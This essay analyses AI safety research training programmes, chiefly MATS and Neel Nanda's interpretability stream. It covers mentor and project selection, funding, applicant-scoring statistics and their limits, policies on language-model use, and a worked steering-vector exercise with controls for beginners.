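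SPAR and AI Safety Camp settle on projects before forming teams. AI Safety Camp's project leads write proposals, and the organisers approve some before anyone applies to join. In an invitation to prospective leads, AI Safety Camp asked whether a remote team could finish the project in three months and suggested that people with ambitious plans choose a smaller part. It also said it would reject projects it expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Leads could apply for a $1,500 stipend for the whole programme.

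PIBBSS applicants don't need a project when they apply. According to Principles of Intelligence's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship*, they develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews before the fellowship starts. This suits people from other fields, who may know a great deal about ecosystems or brains but not which AI safety questions their knowledge could help with.

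The main argument for letting the mentor choose the project is that it saves time. A scholar who needs three weeks to find a question has used a quarter of a 12-week programme. Mentors also know which ideas people have already tried, and will probably pay more attention to a project they proposed. Conmy gives a practical reason in his description of what he wants from applicants, where he writes that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone from scratch to work fast.

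The drawback of giving scholars projects proposed by others is that they may become good at carrying out projects without learning to choose them. LASR tries to address this in its first week, when participants examine a handful of projects and how each is supposed to reduce a risk, then say which they would like to join. LASR tells them that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. This exercise falls short of having participants come up with a project themselves, but it takes only a week, and the organisers have already removed the worst options.

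For interpretability, it seems better for the mentor to choose the first project, because a beginner can easily think of something to measure in a language model but has much more trouble knowing whether the measurement would mean anything. A scholar with an extension has time to choose the next question themselves.

### Fellowships run by the labs

A lab's own fellows have much the same materials to work with as MATS scholars. OpenAI gives its fellows API credits but, according to Help Net Security, no access to its internal systems.

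The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships are not close substitutes for readers mainly interested in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic lists it among the subjects of its safety track, while OpenAI's priority areas include robustness, the oversight of AI agents and privacy-preserving methods for safety, but not interpretability. An OpenAI fellow who wanted to study a model's internals would have to download a model and run it using the fellowship's compute support, because API credits are of limited use for interpretability.

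The larger difference between a lab fellowship and MATS is that one company controls the fellowship. It recruits the fellows, provides the mentors, decides which subjects to support and pays everyone. MATS asks outside advisers to judge the mentors it draws from many organisations. Company control has some advantages for fellows. Their mentors work for the same organisation and can easily consult colleagues, the company has an obvious reason to care about the results, and the pay is good, at least at Anthropic.

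A fellow in an AI company's programme who suspects that one of the company's favourite methods doesn't work has a conflict of interest, because they depend on the company for money and supervision and may hope for a job there. The conflict is milder for MATS scholars with mentors from a lab, because MATS pays them and employs their research manager.

Anthropic has also expanded its programme beyond safety research. Business Today describes five tracks, including one on reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and one on machine-learning systems and performance. These two suit engineers who want to train and debug large models. The total number of Anthropic fellows is therefore a poor measure of how many people it trains in safety, let alone in interpretability.

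### Mentors willing, places scarce

MATS expected to have 80 places for scholars in its winter 2024-25 cohort, but the 87 mentor applicants wanted 223 scholars between them. The cohort could have been almost three times as large if the number of willing mentors had been the only limit.

Willing mentors aren't necessarily good ones, so MATS has to choose among them. Its staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on what MATS calls a "chain of trust". MATS chooses advisers, who help select the mentors. The mentors then select scholars, who often choose the specific project. MATS staff oversee each stage.

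For that winter, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30. The 12 who were available came from safety teams at large AI companies, research non-profits, policy think-tanks and organisations that make grants for AI safety. In their applications, prospective mentors described their field, their experience and the projects they might supervise. Advisers then rated the applicants whose work they knew best and suggested how many scholars each should supervise. At least three advisers reviewed every applicant except one who applied late, and the median applicant had four reviews.

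MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of seven out of ten or higher. It accepted some of those rated between five and seven, to widen the range of research and counter any biases among the advisers. It paid particular attention to specialist advisers when considering neglected subjects. It also considered how confident the advisers were and any conflicts of interest.

MATS set these cut-offs partly to fit the 80 places, so a mentor rejected with a rating of six may still have been capable of supervising someone. A larger programme might have accepted them.

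In this process, interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors were selected less often than applicants from other subjects, including evaluations, oversight and control. This fits the organisers' earlier decision to reduce interpretability's share, although the advisers' ratings may explain some of the difference. But interpretability had a larger share of the scholars than of the mentors, so its mentors had more scholars each than average. That winter the median scholar shared a mentor with two others, up from one the previous summer.

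A commenter on MATS's account of the process objected that outsiders couldn't use it to judge the advisers, because it meant very little that some had worked at a large lab or were interested in AI control. The commenter argued that if MATS wanted people to trust its criteria, it should give much more specific information or, ideally, publish the advisers' names, so that someone would be accountable.

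MATS defended its approach in the account itself, saying it wanted funders and collaborators to see the structure of the process even though it could not share details such as what a particular adviser had said about an applicant. There is good reason to keep the ratings private, because in a field where many people know each other, advisers would probably be less honest if they expected applicants to read their comments.

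MATS could name the twelve advisers without revealing their ratings, so keeping the ratings private does not require keeping the advisers anonymous. Naming them would have a real drawback, since some might refuse to take part or give kinder scores. But the advisers included people from grantmaking organisations, and MATS also gets money from such organisations, so an outsider can reasonably want to know whether any of the advisers were also involved in funding MATS.

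By summer 2026 MATS had found many more mentors it was willing to accept. This could mean that there were more good mentors, or only that MATS had made room for people it would earlier have turned away.

Other programmes avoid the shortage of places by asking less of mentors. SPAR accepts mentors who can commit as little as two hours a week. It generally looks for about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar has, so a MATS scholar could start supervising at SPAR a few months after finishing. These lower requirements considerably increase the supply of mentors, but a participant's supervisor may have only recently completed their own first project.

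ARENA barely needs research mentors, because teaching assistants can help people through exercises with known answers. It expected about 30 participants in autumn 2026. The course can reach more people than that, because its materials are public and ARENA runs an online group for people studying alone.

Extensions make the shortage of places worse. If three-quarters of the 120 scholars from summer 2026 continued for at least six months, about 90 would still need supervision and money when the next two cohorts arrived. MATS could take more beginners if it gave fewer extensions, but scholars would then lose much of the time they use to finish their papers.

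### Funders and the cost of a scholar

The independent programmes depend heavily on donations, often from the same sources. In 2024 MATS received money from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Foresight Institute, Craig Falls, and several people who gave through Manifund, an online platform for grants. Principles of Intelligence lists Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders. LASR received £230,010 from Open Philanthropy, according to the donor's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. A change of mind at one donor could therefore affect several programmes at once.

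There is no reliable figure for what any of these programmes spends on each scholar, but adding up what the scholar receives gives at least part of the cost.

A MATS scholar on a technical track in winter 2027 can receive about $60,000 in stipend and compute over 12 weeks, if they use the whole compute budget. This excludes housing, meals, travel, office space and staff. A six-month extension adds about $46,000 in stipend alone. An Anthropic fellow in the United States receives roughly $125,000 in pay and compute over four months.

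At LASR's current rate, the £230,010 grant would pay stipends for 15 people, with nothing left for food, flights or staff. This is only a rough guide to scale, because LASR may have other funders and its stipend may have been different when it received the grant.

SPAR costs far less per participant because it pays no stipend and needs no housing. But a programme's budget per participant leaves out the mentors' time, which MATS thanks its mentors for volunteering. A mentor who meets three scholars for an hour each per week spends 36 hours in meetings over a 12-week programme, nearly a full working week, not counting time spent reading drafts.

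## How are scholars chosen?

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. Three years later it accepted 4.3% of the people who filled in its first form, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS's organisers gave both figures. For summer 2026, MATS had 2,203 applicants and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%.

The 2026 figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026. It almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it draws on MATS's application records and one part is titled *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* Its technical notes mention a configuration file for Claude, Anthropic's language model, which suggests Claude did some of the work. Some of the written conclusions don't match the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables deserve more trust.

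The rise from 4.3% to 5.7% overstates the change, because the later figure counts offers. Only 108 people accepted one, or 4.9% of applicants. The number of people interested may not have changed much either. The analysis shows completed applications rising from 1,454 in summer 2025 to 2,210 in summer 2026, but in 2025 applicants also had to complete a separate application for at least one stream, as MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* explains. Many evidently gave up before that, since a cohort of 98 at 4.3% implies that about 2,300 people started.

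### Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda admits scholars to his own stream separately from the rest of MATS. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) gives a deadline of 23 December, almost four weeks before the general one. The top 32 or so applicants would enter a five-week online exploration phase in February, and a minority would continue to the full programme.

Most MATS streams interview their final candidates. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* quotes Nanda as saying that his stream has no interviews and relies heavily on a work task. In the round that closed in August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and gave them a long list of suggestions. They then sent him a write-up and an executive summary, for which they could take up to two more hours. He also accepted applicants' earlier interpretability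 research, but held it to a higher standard.

Ideally, Nanda learns something new from an application. He looks for a hypothesis about a model, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. He values technical skill, scepticism, clear writing and the judgement to pick an interesting problem.

Suppose an applicant trains a linear probe to detect when a model is lying, and the probe is right 95% of the time. That shows some technical skill. A second applicant gets the same result, then tries the probe on a network with random parameters and finds that it does almost as well. The second applicant's result is much less exciting, but their application is probably better by Nanda's criteria.

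An applicant's choice of problem matters partly because Nanda has turned away from complete reverse engineering. By August 2025 he preferred work on models' high-level behaviour or rigorously tested practical uses of interpretability. He still considered other work if it showed strong research skill, but an applicant who prepared from his 2022 problem list could easily choose a subject he now found less exciting.

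### What the task costs applicants

Nanda uses the task because he wants the most promising researchers, who aren't always the ones with the best CVs. He admits his assessments are still very noisy. Of his eight scholars in summer 2025, five had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. Over four recent cohorts he took 33 people, including nine current or recent machine-learning PhD students, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders. People without the usual credentials can therefore get in, but comparing their chances with those of PhD students would require knowing who applied.

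MATS's general application takes one to two hours, according to *Applying to MATS*. Nanda's takes at least a long weekend, and most people who do it won't get a place. Applicants often spend longer, because Nanda lets them do as much general learning as they like before they start the timed task. A student with a free summer can use that time to become fluent with the tools, but a parent with a full-time job probably can't. The task therefore removes some of the advantage of having credentials but favours people with spare time.

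Nanda says he designed the task to be worth doing even for applicants who are rejected. He considers it a fairly realistic simulation of research, and says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it so much that they decided on a research career. These are his own reports, and people who hated the task had less reason to write to him. His argument is still plausible for people who have never tried interpretability and want to know whether they would like it, but it is much weaker for experienced researchers, who already know whether they do.

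The task would be hard to extend to all of MATS. If each of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 had spent 12 hours on it, they would have worked more than 26,000 hours in total, or about 13 years of full-time work, for 126 offers. Reviewers would also have had to read 2,203 research reports.

### Central review in summer 2026

Each MATS stream used to review its own applicants. MATS added some central review in the round before summer 2026, then introduced a three-stage central process for that summer.

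Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad tracks. The empirical track, which covers most experimental work on models, attracted 1,683 applicants. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed.

At the second stage, a language model scored each applicant against written rubrics. On the empirical track, MATS combined these scores into a single composite score, and the top 600 or so applicants advanced. This stage removed more people than any other.

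At the third stage, applicants chose streams, and each stream reviewed its own applicants. Many streams set their own tests or held interviews. According to the analysis, streams contacted 519 applicants and ranked 189 of them. MATS made offers to 126 of those ranked and put the other 63 on a waiting list. Of the 108 people who accepted, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three.

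The analysis counts 1,059 applicants at the third stage, but the "top 600" includes only those on the empirical track who qualified through their composite score. Others on that track qualified in other ways, including 14 with very high coding-test scores and 133 whom MATS added because the language model recommended them for particular streams. The 1,059 also includes the policy, governance, theory and computing tracks, and counts everyone who had at least one stream on their third-stage list. A third count, based on the furthest stage in each applicant's record, is 804. Applicants who reached the third stage had a 12% chance of an offer if there were 1,059 of them, or 16% if there were 804.

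The language model also advised streams on whether to consider each applicant. It had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom streams went on to rank, and the analyst therefore calls it a good screen. But recommending the same number of people at random would have caught about 91% of them, because the model made a positive recommendation in 91% of all cases. The strength of its recommendations was more informative. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly recommended to them, 2.1% of those it weakly recommended and 0.7% of those it advised against.

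### The formula and career changers

MATS calculated the composite for empirical applicants as follows:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding these up, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

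An invented applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research skills, 70 for machine-learning engineering, 60 for software engineering, 90 for mathematics and 70 for soft skills. (The real scores run from 0 to 4.) The technical execution score is 35 + 18 + 18 = 71. If the applicant's research experience is directly relevant, the composite is 40 + 24.85 + 10.5 = 75.35. If it is adjacent, the composite is 69.35. If it is distant, the research score falls from 80 to 48 and the composite is 59.35.

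Even with full marks for technical execution and soft skills, the applicant with distant experience would have a composite score of only 74, below that of the otherwise ordinary applicant with direct experience.

The multiplier takes the most points from people who are already good researchers in another field. An engineer with a research score of 20 loses four points, while a physicist with a score of 80 loses 16. MATS tells applicants that many successful scholars come from mathematics, physics and other analytical fields, and that prior machine-learning experience isn't required, but the formula can still make entry considerably harder for them. The discount has some justification, since a strong record in experimental physics may be a weak predictor of how someone will do with language models. A career changer who completes even a small interpretability project before applying might move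 from "distant" to "adjacent", which would add ten points to the physicist's score in this example.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. The analyst later calculated which weights would best have predicted the streams' rankings, using data on 480 third-stage applicants, 65 of whom a stream had ranked. The calculation gave research skills slightly more weight than MATS had, mathematics more than three times as much, and machine-learning engineering none. The new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than MATS's did, even on the data used to calculate them, so they aren't a strong case for a new formula.

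The weights in MATS's formula may matter more for interpretability than for other subjects. In the analysis, empirical interpretability streams particularly valued mathematics and research skills, while streams on control and oversight valued software engineering and soft skills. Mathematics makes up only 7% of the composite score, so a strong mathematician could fail the central screen before reaching the streams most likely to want them.

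Career changers are also less likely to know someone at an AI safety organisation who could write them a reference, the type of reference most strongly associated with being ranked. They can apply again, though, and a single rejection is weak evidence that someone should give up. Streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 new ones. The analyst suggests that people may have improved since their first attempt, or that those who came close were more likely to return.

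### Where the two systems disagree

Some people went through both Nanda's process and the central one. Of 23 Nanda trainees in the central records for summer 2026, 14 failed the second stage. Eight of those 14 still received a ranking from at least one stream, about the same proportion as among those who passed (five of nine).

Some of these rankings may have come from Nanda, so they are not an independent check on his judgement. They still show that a mentor who had seen people's research often disagreed with a score calculated from their application materials. The analyst notes that the trainees who failed were well below the cut-off, so MATS could not have included them by lowering it slightly.

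Many MATS streams asked for a short "research taste" test, in which some central applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. This resembles part of what Nanda tests. Among the 393 people who took it, the results predicted streams' rankings about as well as the composite did. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so the test probably measured something the composite missed. The test takes much less time than 12 hours of research, but it only asks applicants to judge a project, not to carry one out.

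### Do the scores identify good scholars?

The selection analysis uses streams' rankings, mentors' ratings and later publications to examine whether selection scores predict who gets in and who does well, since a score can predict admission without predicting later performance.

Several of its results use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The results for mentor ratings use correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and R², the share of the variation in ratings that the application data account for.

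| Predictor | Outcome | Round | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | Ranking by a stream | Summer 2026, whole empirical track | 1,683 | AUC 0.82 |
| Composite | Ranking by a stream | Summer 2026, third stage only | 791 | AUC 0.68 |
| Coding test | Admission | Winter 2024-25 | 499 | AUC 0.71 |
| Coding test | Admission | Summer 2025 | 894 | AUC 0.70 |
| Coding test | Admission | Winter 2025-26 | 924 | AUC 0.78 |
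| Coding test | Mentor ratings | Winter 2024-25 | 57 | correlation −0.11 |
| Coding test | Mentor ratings | Summer 2025 | 70 | correlation −0.18 |
| Coding test | Mentor ratings | Winter 2025-26 | 71 | correlation +0.02 |
| Several application features | Mentor ratings | Winter 2024-25 | 57 | R² 0.08 |
| Several application features | Mentor ratings | Summer 2025 | 67 | R² 0.34 |
| Several application features | Mentor ratings | Winter 2025-26 | 55 | R² 0.26 |
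| Several application features | Any later publication | Four rounds from summer 2024 | 21–87 per round | AUC 0.72–0.78 |

The composite predicts rankings well across the whole empirical track, but partly because MATS used it to decide which applicants the streams would see, and streams couldn't rank the rest. The figure for the third stage alone, 0.68, is a fairer measure and is respectable but not impressive.

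The analyst goes further and recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th or 40th percentile of third-stage applicants, on the grounds that streams almost never rank them. This claim isn't supported by its table, where streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the next, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A cut-off at the 30th percentile would have removed about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the sample. Some of them may have come in by the side routes meant for people with low composites, but a hard cut-off would have excluded them too.

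Mentor ratings matter more, because they describe what scholars did once they arrived. The analyst concludes that applications explain less than 25% of the variation in these ratings, although the figure is above 25% in two of the three rounds. The true figures are probably lower, because a calculation with several predictors and fewer than 70 people always fits some noise. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds.

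The ratings also have problems. Mentors score scholars on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but the four scores mostly rise and fall together. A mentor who likes a scholar's work overall seems to score that scholar higher on all four. Average ratings also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2025-26.

One critic of MATS thinks the typical scholar has got worse and understands less about why AI might be dangerous, because fiercer competition rewards people who are good at meeting the programme's criteria. An organiser replied that scholars' technical ability had consistently improved, and cited mentor ratings as part of the evidence. The flat average ratings in the analysis show no such improvement. They don't show that the critic is right either, since mentors may expect more of scholars than they used to,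 and a good rating from a mentor who wants fast experiments is weak evidence that the scholar understands AI risk.

Publications seem easier to predict, but the samples are tiny and the analyst tested the predictions on the same people used to make them. The summer 2025 sample had only 21 scholars, apparently because the analyst left out 75 others who had gone on to the extension phase. In the two most recent rounds, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's publication record. People who have published before tend to publish again, but this doesn't show that they gained more from the programme or did better research in it.

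### The coding-test paradox

The coding test comes from a company called CodeSignal. In three consecutive rounds, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, higher scorers got no better ratings from their mentors. The analyst calls this a paradox and recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

There is less of a paradox than the name suggests. Mentors can only rate people whom MATS admitted, and that alone weakens the correlation.

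Across the whole population, taller people are much better at basketball. Among professional players, who are nearly all very tall, height is a much weaker predictor of who is best. A coach who looked only at professionals might decide that height was useless and stop considering it when choosing players.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and in simple cases they can calculate its effect. If the correlation among all applicants is *r*, and the scores of admitted people are spread out only *u* times as widely as those of all applicants, the correlation among admitted people is roughly

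*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If a test's true correlation among applicants is 0.40 and scholars' scores have half the spread, the correlation among scholars is 0.21. In a sample of 70, chance can move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction, so a test that was moderately useful for choosing among applicants could look useless among scholars.

Selecting on several qualities makes this worse. A scholar admitted despite a poor coding score probably had another strength, such as an excellent research record, while one with an excellent coding score could get in with a weaker record. Among admitted scholars, good coders may therefore be worse researchers on average than bad coders, even if the two skills are positively correlated in the wider population. This can push the correlation between coding scores and ratings to zero or below.

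Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream in summer 2026 with its own five-hour take-home test in research engineering. Among the 87 people who completed the test, results correlated at only 0.05 with MATS's composite. The analyst warns that the correlation would probably be stronger among applicants in general, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. The same warning applies to the coding test.

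Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found similar results in American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research. None of the admissions measures they examined predicted students' performance, and they found no difference even between students in the top and bottom fifths. Their study also included only students who had been admitted.

The coding results cover 198 ratings across three rounds, enough to make a strong positive relationship between coding scores and ratings unlikely among admitted scholars. MATS therefore has little reason to prefer a brilliant coder to a very good one. The results don't show whether it can safely ignore the difference between a competent coder and a poor one. The only direct way to find out would be to admit some people without regard to their coding scores and see how they do.

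### Using language models to apply

Nanda strongly encourages applicants to use language models for the task, including coding and writing, because he wants to know how well they will do research, and researchers use these tools. He provides a large file of papers, tutorials and source code for applicants to paste into a model. Applicants remain responsible for the result, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine-generated text.

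The central process was less permissive about AI use. MATS labelled 24 of the 393 people who took the research-taste test as having cheated by misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as that of applicants in the top category. Streams ranked three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 people in the top category. A test that language models can pass this easily needs either supervision or a rule like Nanda's that lets everyone use them.

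MATS also ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose reasoning about the most important AI risks was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasoning was classified as human-written. The analyst couldn't tell whether reviewers had penalised the style or the answers were worse.

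Pangram can also be wrong, and the analyst notes that the risk is greater for people who write in a second language and use a model to correct their English. They could lose a place for doing something Nanda recommends. MATS suggests in its advice for applicants that they use language models to understand papers and brainstorm, which leaves it unclear how much help with the writing is acceptable. The analyst recommended publishing an explicit policy.

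## How do scholars learn to do research?

Scholars learn mainly by doing projects, while an experienced researcher corrects their mistakes every week. Neel Nanda says that about 32 of the applicants to his programme work online for five weeks, and about eight of them then spend 12 weeks in person writing papers.

### Five weeks online

For the first three weeks of the exploration phase, participants work part-time. They read papers, go to talks and work together on small projects lasting several days, and they decide how to divide their time. For the last two weeks, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chooses whom to keep, based largely on the sprints.

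The sprint gives him much more to judge than the application task did. Two people working full-time for two weeks put in about 160 hours between them, compared with the 12 or so that an applicant spends alone.

According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, the exploration phase for that round ran from 2 February to 6 March, with decisions in mid-March and the in-person phase from 1 June to 21 August. Someone with a job could therefore take two weeks' leave for the sprint and resign only after being offered a place. In the previous round, most events took place between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is awkward for people in Asia.

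Nanda warns applicants that some people find this phase very stressful. Participants are generally nice to each other, partly because they need partners, but they know that about three in four of them won't continue. Working in pairs may add to the stress, since a participant's partner is also a rival for a place and a weak partner could spoil both people's chances.

He also warns them that the phase has very little structure. He offers talks, resources and advice, but he is one person supporting more than 30 of them. He says this works very well for some people and poorly for others.

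About 24 people leave after the sprint. They receive a stipend for the five weeks, which MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* put at $4,800 in an earlier round, and they can apply again. In summer 2025, five of those who left found other mentors in the same MATS cohort, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. These groups may overlap. If that round was the usual size, between a third and two-thirds of those who left got a mentor or help with a paper.

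Nanda reports that the median participant rates the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. That is encouraging, but participants have to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, and people tend to think well of something they have just worked hard at for five weeks.

### Ninety minutes a week

The eight who continue also work in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over the 12 weeks, and answers some questions on Slack. The scholars have to make most of their decisions without him. He tells applicants that he expects independence and that past scholars say he can be fairly blunt.

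Can 18 hours make much difference? Nanda thinks so, because the skills that scholars lack are ones that a mentor can apply very quickly.

He divides research into four activities. A researcher comes up with a problem, explores it without a firm hypothesis, tests the hypotheses that emerge, and writes up the result. Exploring and testing involve many skills that people can learn fast because they see their mistakes quickly. A bug may crash a scholar's program within seconds, and a badly chosen plot is obviously useless as soon as it appears.

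Choosing a good problem is much harder to learn. A scholar who picks a bad one may not find out for months, and even then may not know whether the idea was wrong or they carried it out badly. Nanda calls this kind of judgement "research taste", which also includes designing experiments and knowing when to abandon a direction.

He advises beginners to learn the skills with the fastest feedback first. When they need taste, he advises them to "find a way to cheat", such as making a small extension to somebody else's paper or asking a mentor for a problem.

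Research taste takes years to acquire, but a mentor who has it can apply it quickly. If a scholar has had flat results for three days and can't decide whether to carry on, a mentor who has seen several similar projects fail might settle the matter in a minute, while the scholar could take another fortnight to find out. Nanda describes his main role as lending scholars his taste while they develop their own. As an exercise, he recommends that scholars explain the mentor's view back in their own words and ask what they have got wrong.

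This resembles Gleave and colleagues' argument for good PhD supervision, but over 12 weeks there is a greater risk that scholars rely on their mentor's judgement without developing their own. The extension phase partly tests whether they have developed it, because mentors do less. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that this made research managers more helpful in that phase. Scholars were very happy overall, though some had trouble with motivation and productivity.

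A mentor can also pass on poor research taste. In September 2025 Nanda called small refinements of sparse autoencoders a fad that was ending, and said some of his own papers were part of it. MATS's *Neel Nanda* dates his loss of confidence in ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. Scholars who relied on his judgement before then would have relied on views he has since given up. He accepts that many mentors are not great researchers, and he is sure at least one paper he recently co-authored is substantially false.

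### From tutorials to sprints

Nanda recommends three stages for people learning the field, with or without a programme.

The first is learning the basics, which should take at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours. Learners write a simple transformer themselves and practise a few techniques on a small model. The essential techniques, in his view, are activation patching, linear probes, using sparse autoencoders, and finding the texts that most strongly activate a given part of a model. Learners should be able to explain each technique to a friend, but they can look things up while coding. He warns academics in particular against spending months reading papers before they run anything.

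Some scholars start a programme without knowing the basics. In *Fellowship experience* (2025), a fellow in a programme other than MATS regrets not using the two weeks before it started to learn about activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the main areas of the field.

In the second stage, learners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. These projects don't need original questions or publishable results. Nanda suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and trying another approach after two hours of learning nothing. If two or three approaches fail, learners can choose another problem. After each project, they should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong.

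In the third stage, learners work in sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they decide whether to continue the project or switch to another, and they should switch unless the project looks really promising. They also start to practise coming up with ideas, for instance by setting aside an hour to write down at least 20, and they start writing up their work for other people.

Pivoting by default keeps beginners from spending three months on their first ambitious idea. They will also drop some projects that needed two more weeks, but this seems acceptable for someone who is learning, because several short projects give more practice at choosing what to work on than one long project does.

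### A starter project in full

One of Nanda's exercises for beginners is to use a steering vector to make a language model sound happier. The exercise suits GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 768 numbers at every layer.

The learner asks another language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 on all 64, and records the activations at a middle layer, such as the sixth. They leave out the first token of each prompt, because its activations are often abnormally large and would distort the average. They then calculate

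v = mean activation(happy) − mean activation(sad).

The vector v is the direction from the average sad prompt to the average happy one. While GPT-2 responds to some new prompts, the learner changes each activation *h* at that layer to

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. Finally, a language model rates how happy the responses sound.

With two numbers per activation instead of 768, the happy average might be (3, 1) and the sad average (1, 2), so their difference is v = (2, −1). Adding αv to an activation of (0, 4) gives (2, 3) when α = 1 and (4, 2) when α = 2. Learners have to try many values of α, because a small value may have no effect and a large one can turn the text into nonsense.

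If the ratings rise, the learner has a result but doesn't yet know what caused it. A mentor would probably ask for several controls.

| Control | What the scholar does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Adds several random vectors of the same length as v | Any push of this size makes the text sound happier |
| Mixed groups | Builds a vector from two groups that each contain happy and sad prompts, then scales it to the length of v | Any difference between groups of ordinary prompts has this effect |
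| Fluency | Rates coherence separately and reads some of the responses | The ratings rose because the model repeats words like "joy" |
| Reversal | Subtracts αv instead of adding it | Pushing either way along this direction makes the text happier |
| Unrelated prompts | Tests the vector on subjects that were not in the original 64 prompts | The vector carries a topic, such as weddings, more than a mood |
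| Blind rating | Hides which responses came from the steered model | The rater expects steered text to be happier |

Suppose the average rating is 4 out of 10 without steering, 7 with v and 6 with random vectors of the same length. Two of the three points gained with v could then have come from adding any vector of that length, and only one is specific to v. The scholar should try several random vectors, since a single one might have an unusual effect by chance. In 768 dimensions a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to v (the typical cosine is about 0.04), so it is a good way to test the effect of a push with no particular connection to happiness.

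A common way to check fluency is to measure how predictable the text is to the original model, but "joy joy joy joy" is very predictable and would pass. Reading 20 responses may be more useful.

If the vector passes all these tests, the scholar can conclude that adding it makes GPT-2's text happier, but not that GPT-2 uses this direction when it writes happy text normally. To test that, they could remove each activation's component along v and see whether responses to happy prompts become less happy. If little changes, the model probably has other ways to produce the same mood.

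A beginner could do all of this in a few days. The calculation is only a subtraction, so they learn mostly by looking for other explanations for the result.

### Other ways to supervise

Most MATS mentors run nothing like the exploration phase, so their scholars usually settle on a project after the main programme starts.

Scholars in the megastream, the large joint stream in which researchers pitch projects, quickly learn what many experienced people consider worth doing. While trying projects out, they also practise finding the experiment that could rule out an idea with the least effort. They get less practice at inventing projects, unless they pitch one themselves. According to MATS, each project's primary mentor is also the main decision-maker on its key milestones.

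Arthur Conmy, a former MATS scholar, meets his scholars as a group so they can learn from criticism of one another's experiments, though each gets less time to discuss their own. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* says he likes scholars to collaborate and would try to pair newcomers with others, possibly scholars on an extension, so that a beginner could ask someone who had the same problem a few months earlier. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on.

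The Alignment Research Center (ARC) places scholars in its office, among its staff. This suits ARC's mathematical research, because someone can work for days on a proof before noticing that an early step was wrong. A colleague at the next desk might catch the mistake, which would not show up in a plot. Some of ARC's scholars also work with several mentors.

Team Shard, led by Alex Turner and Alex Cloud, spends much longer looking for a research question. A scholar who worked with them from January to March 2026 writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that the team spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments, while most teams seemed to take two weeks at most. The long search is probably better training in choosing problems than any pitch session, but it left only seven weeks for the project.

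One MATS scholar had never used a GPU, the type of chip on which researchers run large models, before joining the programme. The team's week centred on a Thursday meeting of just under an hour, "where experiments went to die and then be reborn again". The scholar sometimes found it crushing to learn that a whole day's work had been doomed from the start, but found the feedback extremely valuable. The scholar also avoided two dead ends by learning, in casual conversation over dinner, that other people were already pursuing two promising ideas.

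One scholar estimated that most people at MATS worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and a few more hours at weekends, well above the 40 hours a week that MATS requires. The scholar found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of food, housing and most other chores. This is one person's experience, and someone with children could hardly keep such hours.

Lee Sharkey, who also mentors interpretability scholars, writes in MATS's *Lee Sharkey* that projects in interpretability "are never finished, only abandoned", and he looks for applicants conscientious enough to bring one to a reasonable state. He also prefers projects informed by parameter decomposition, an attempt to split a network's parameters into understandable parts. Scholars in his stream may therefore get less practice than Nanda's at dropping a direction and more at making one work.

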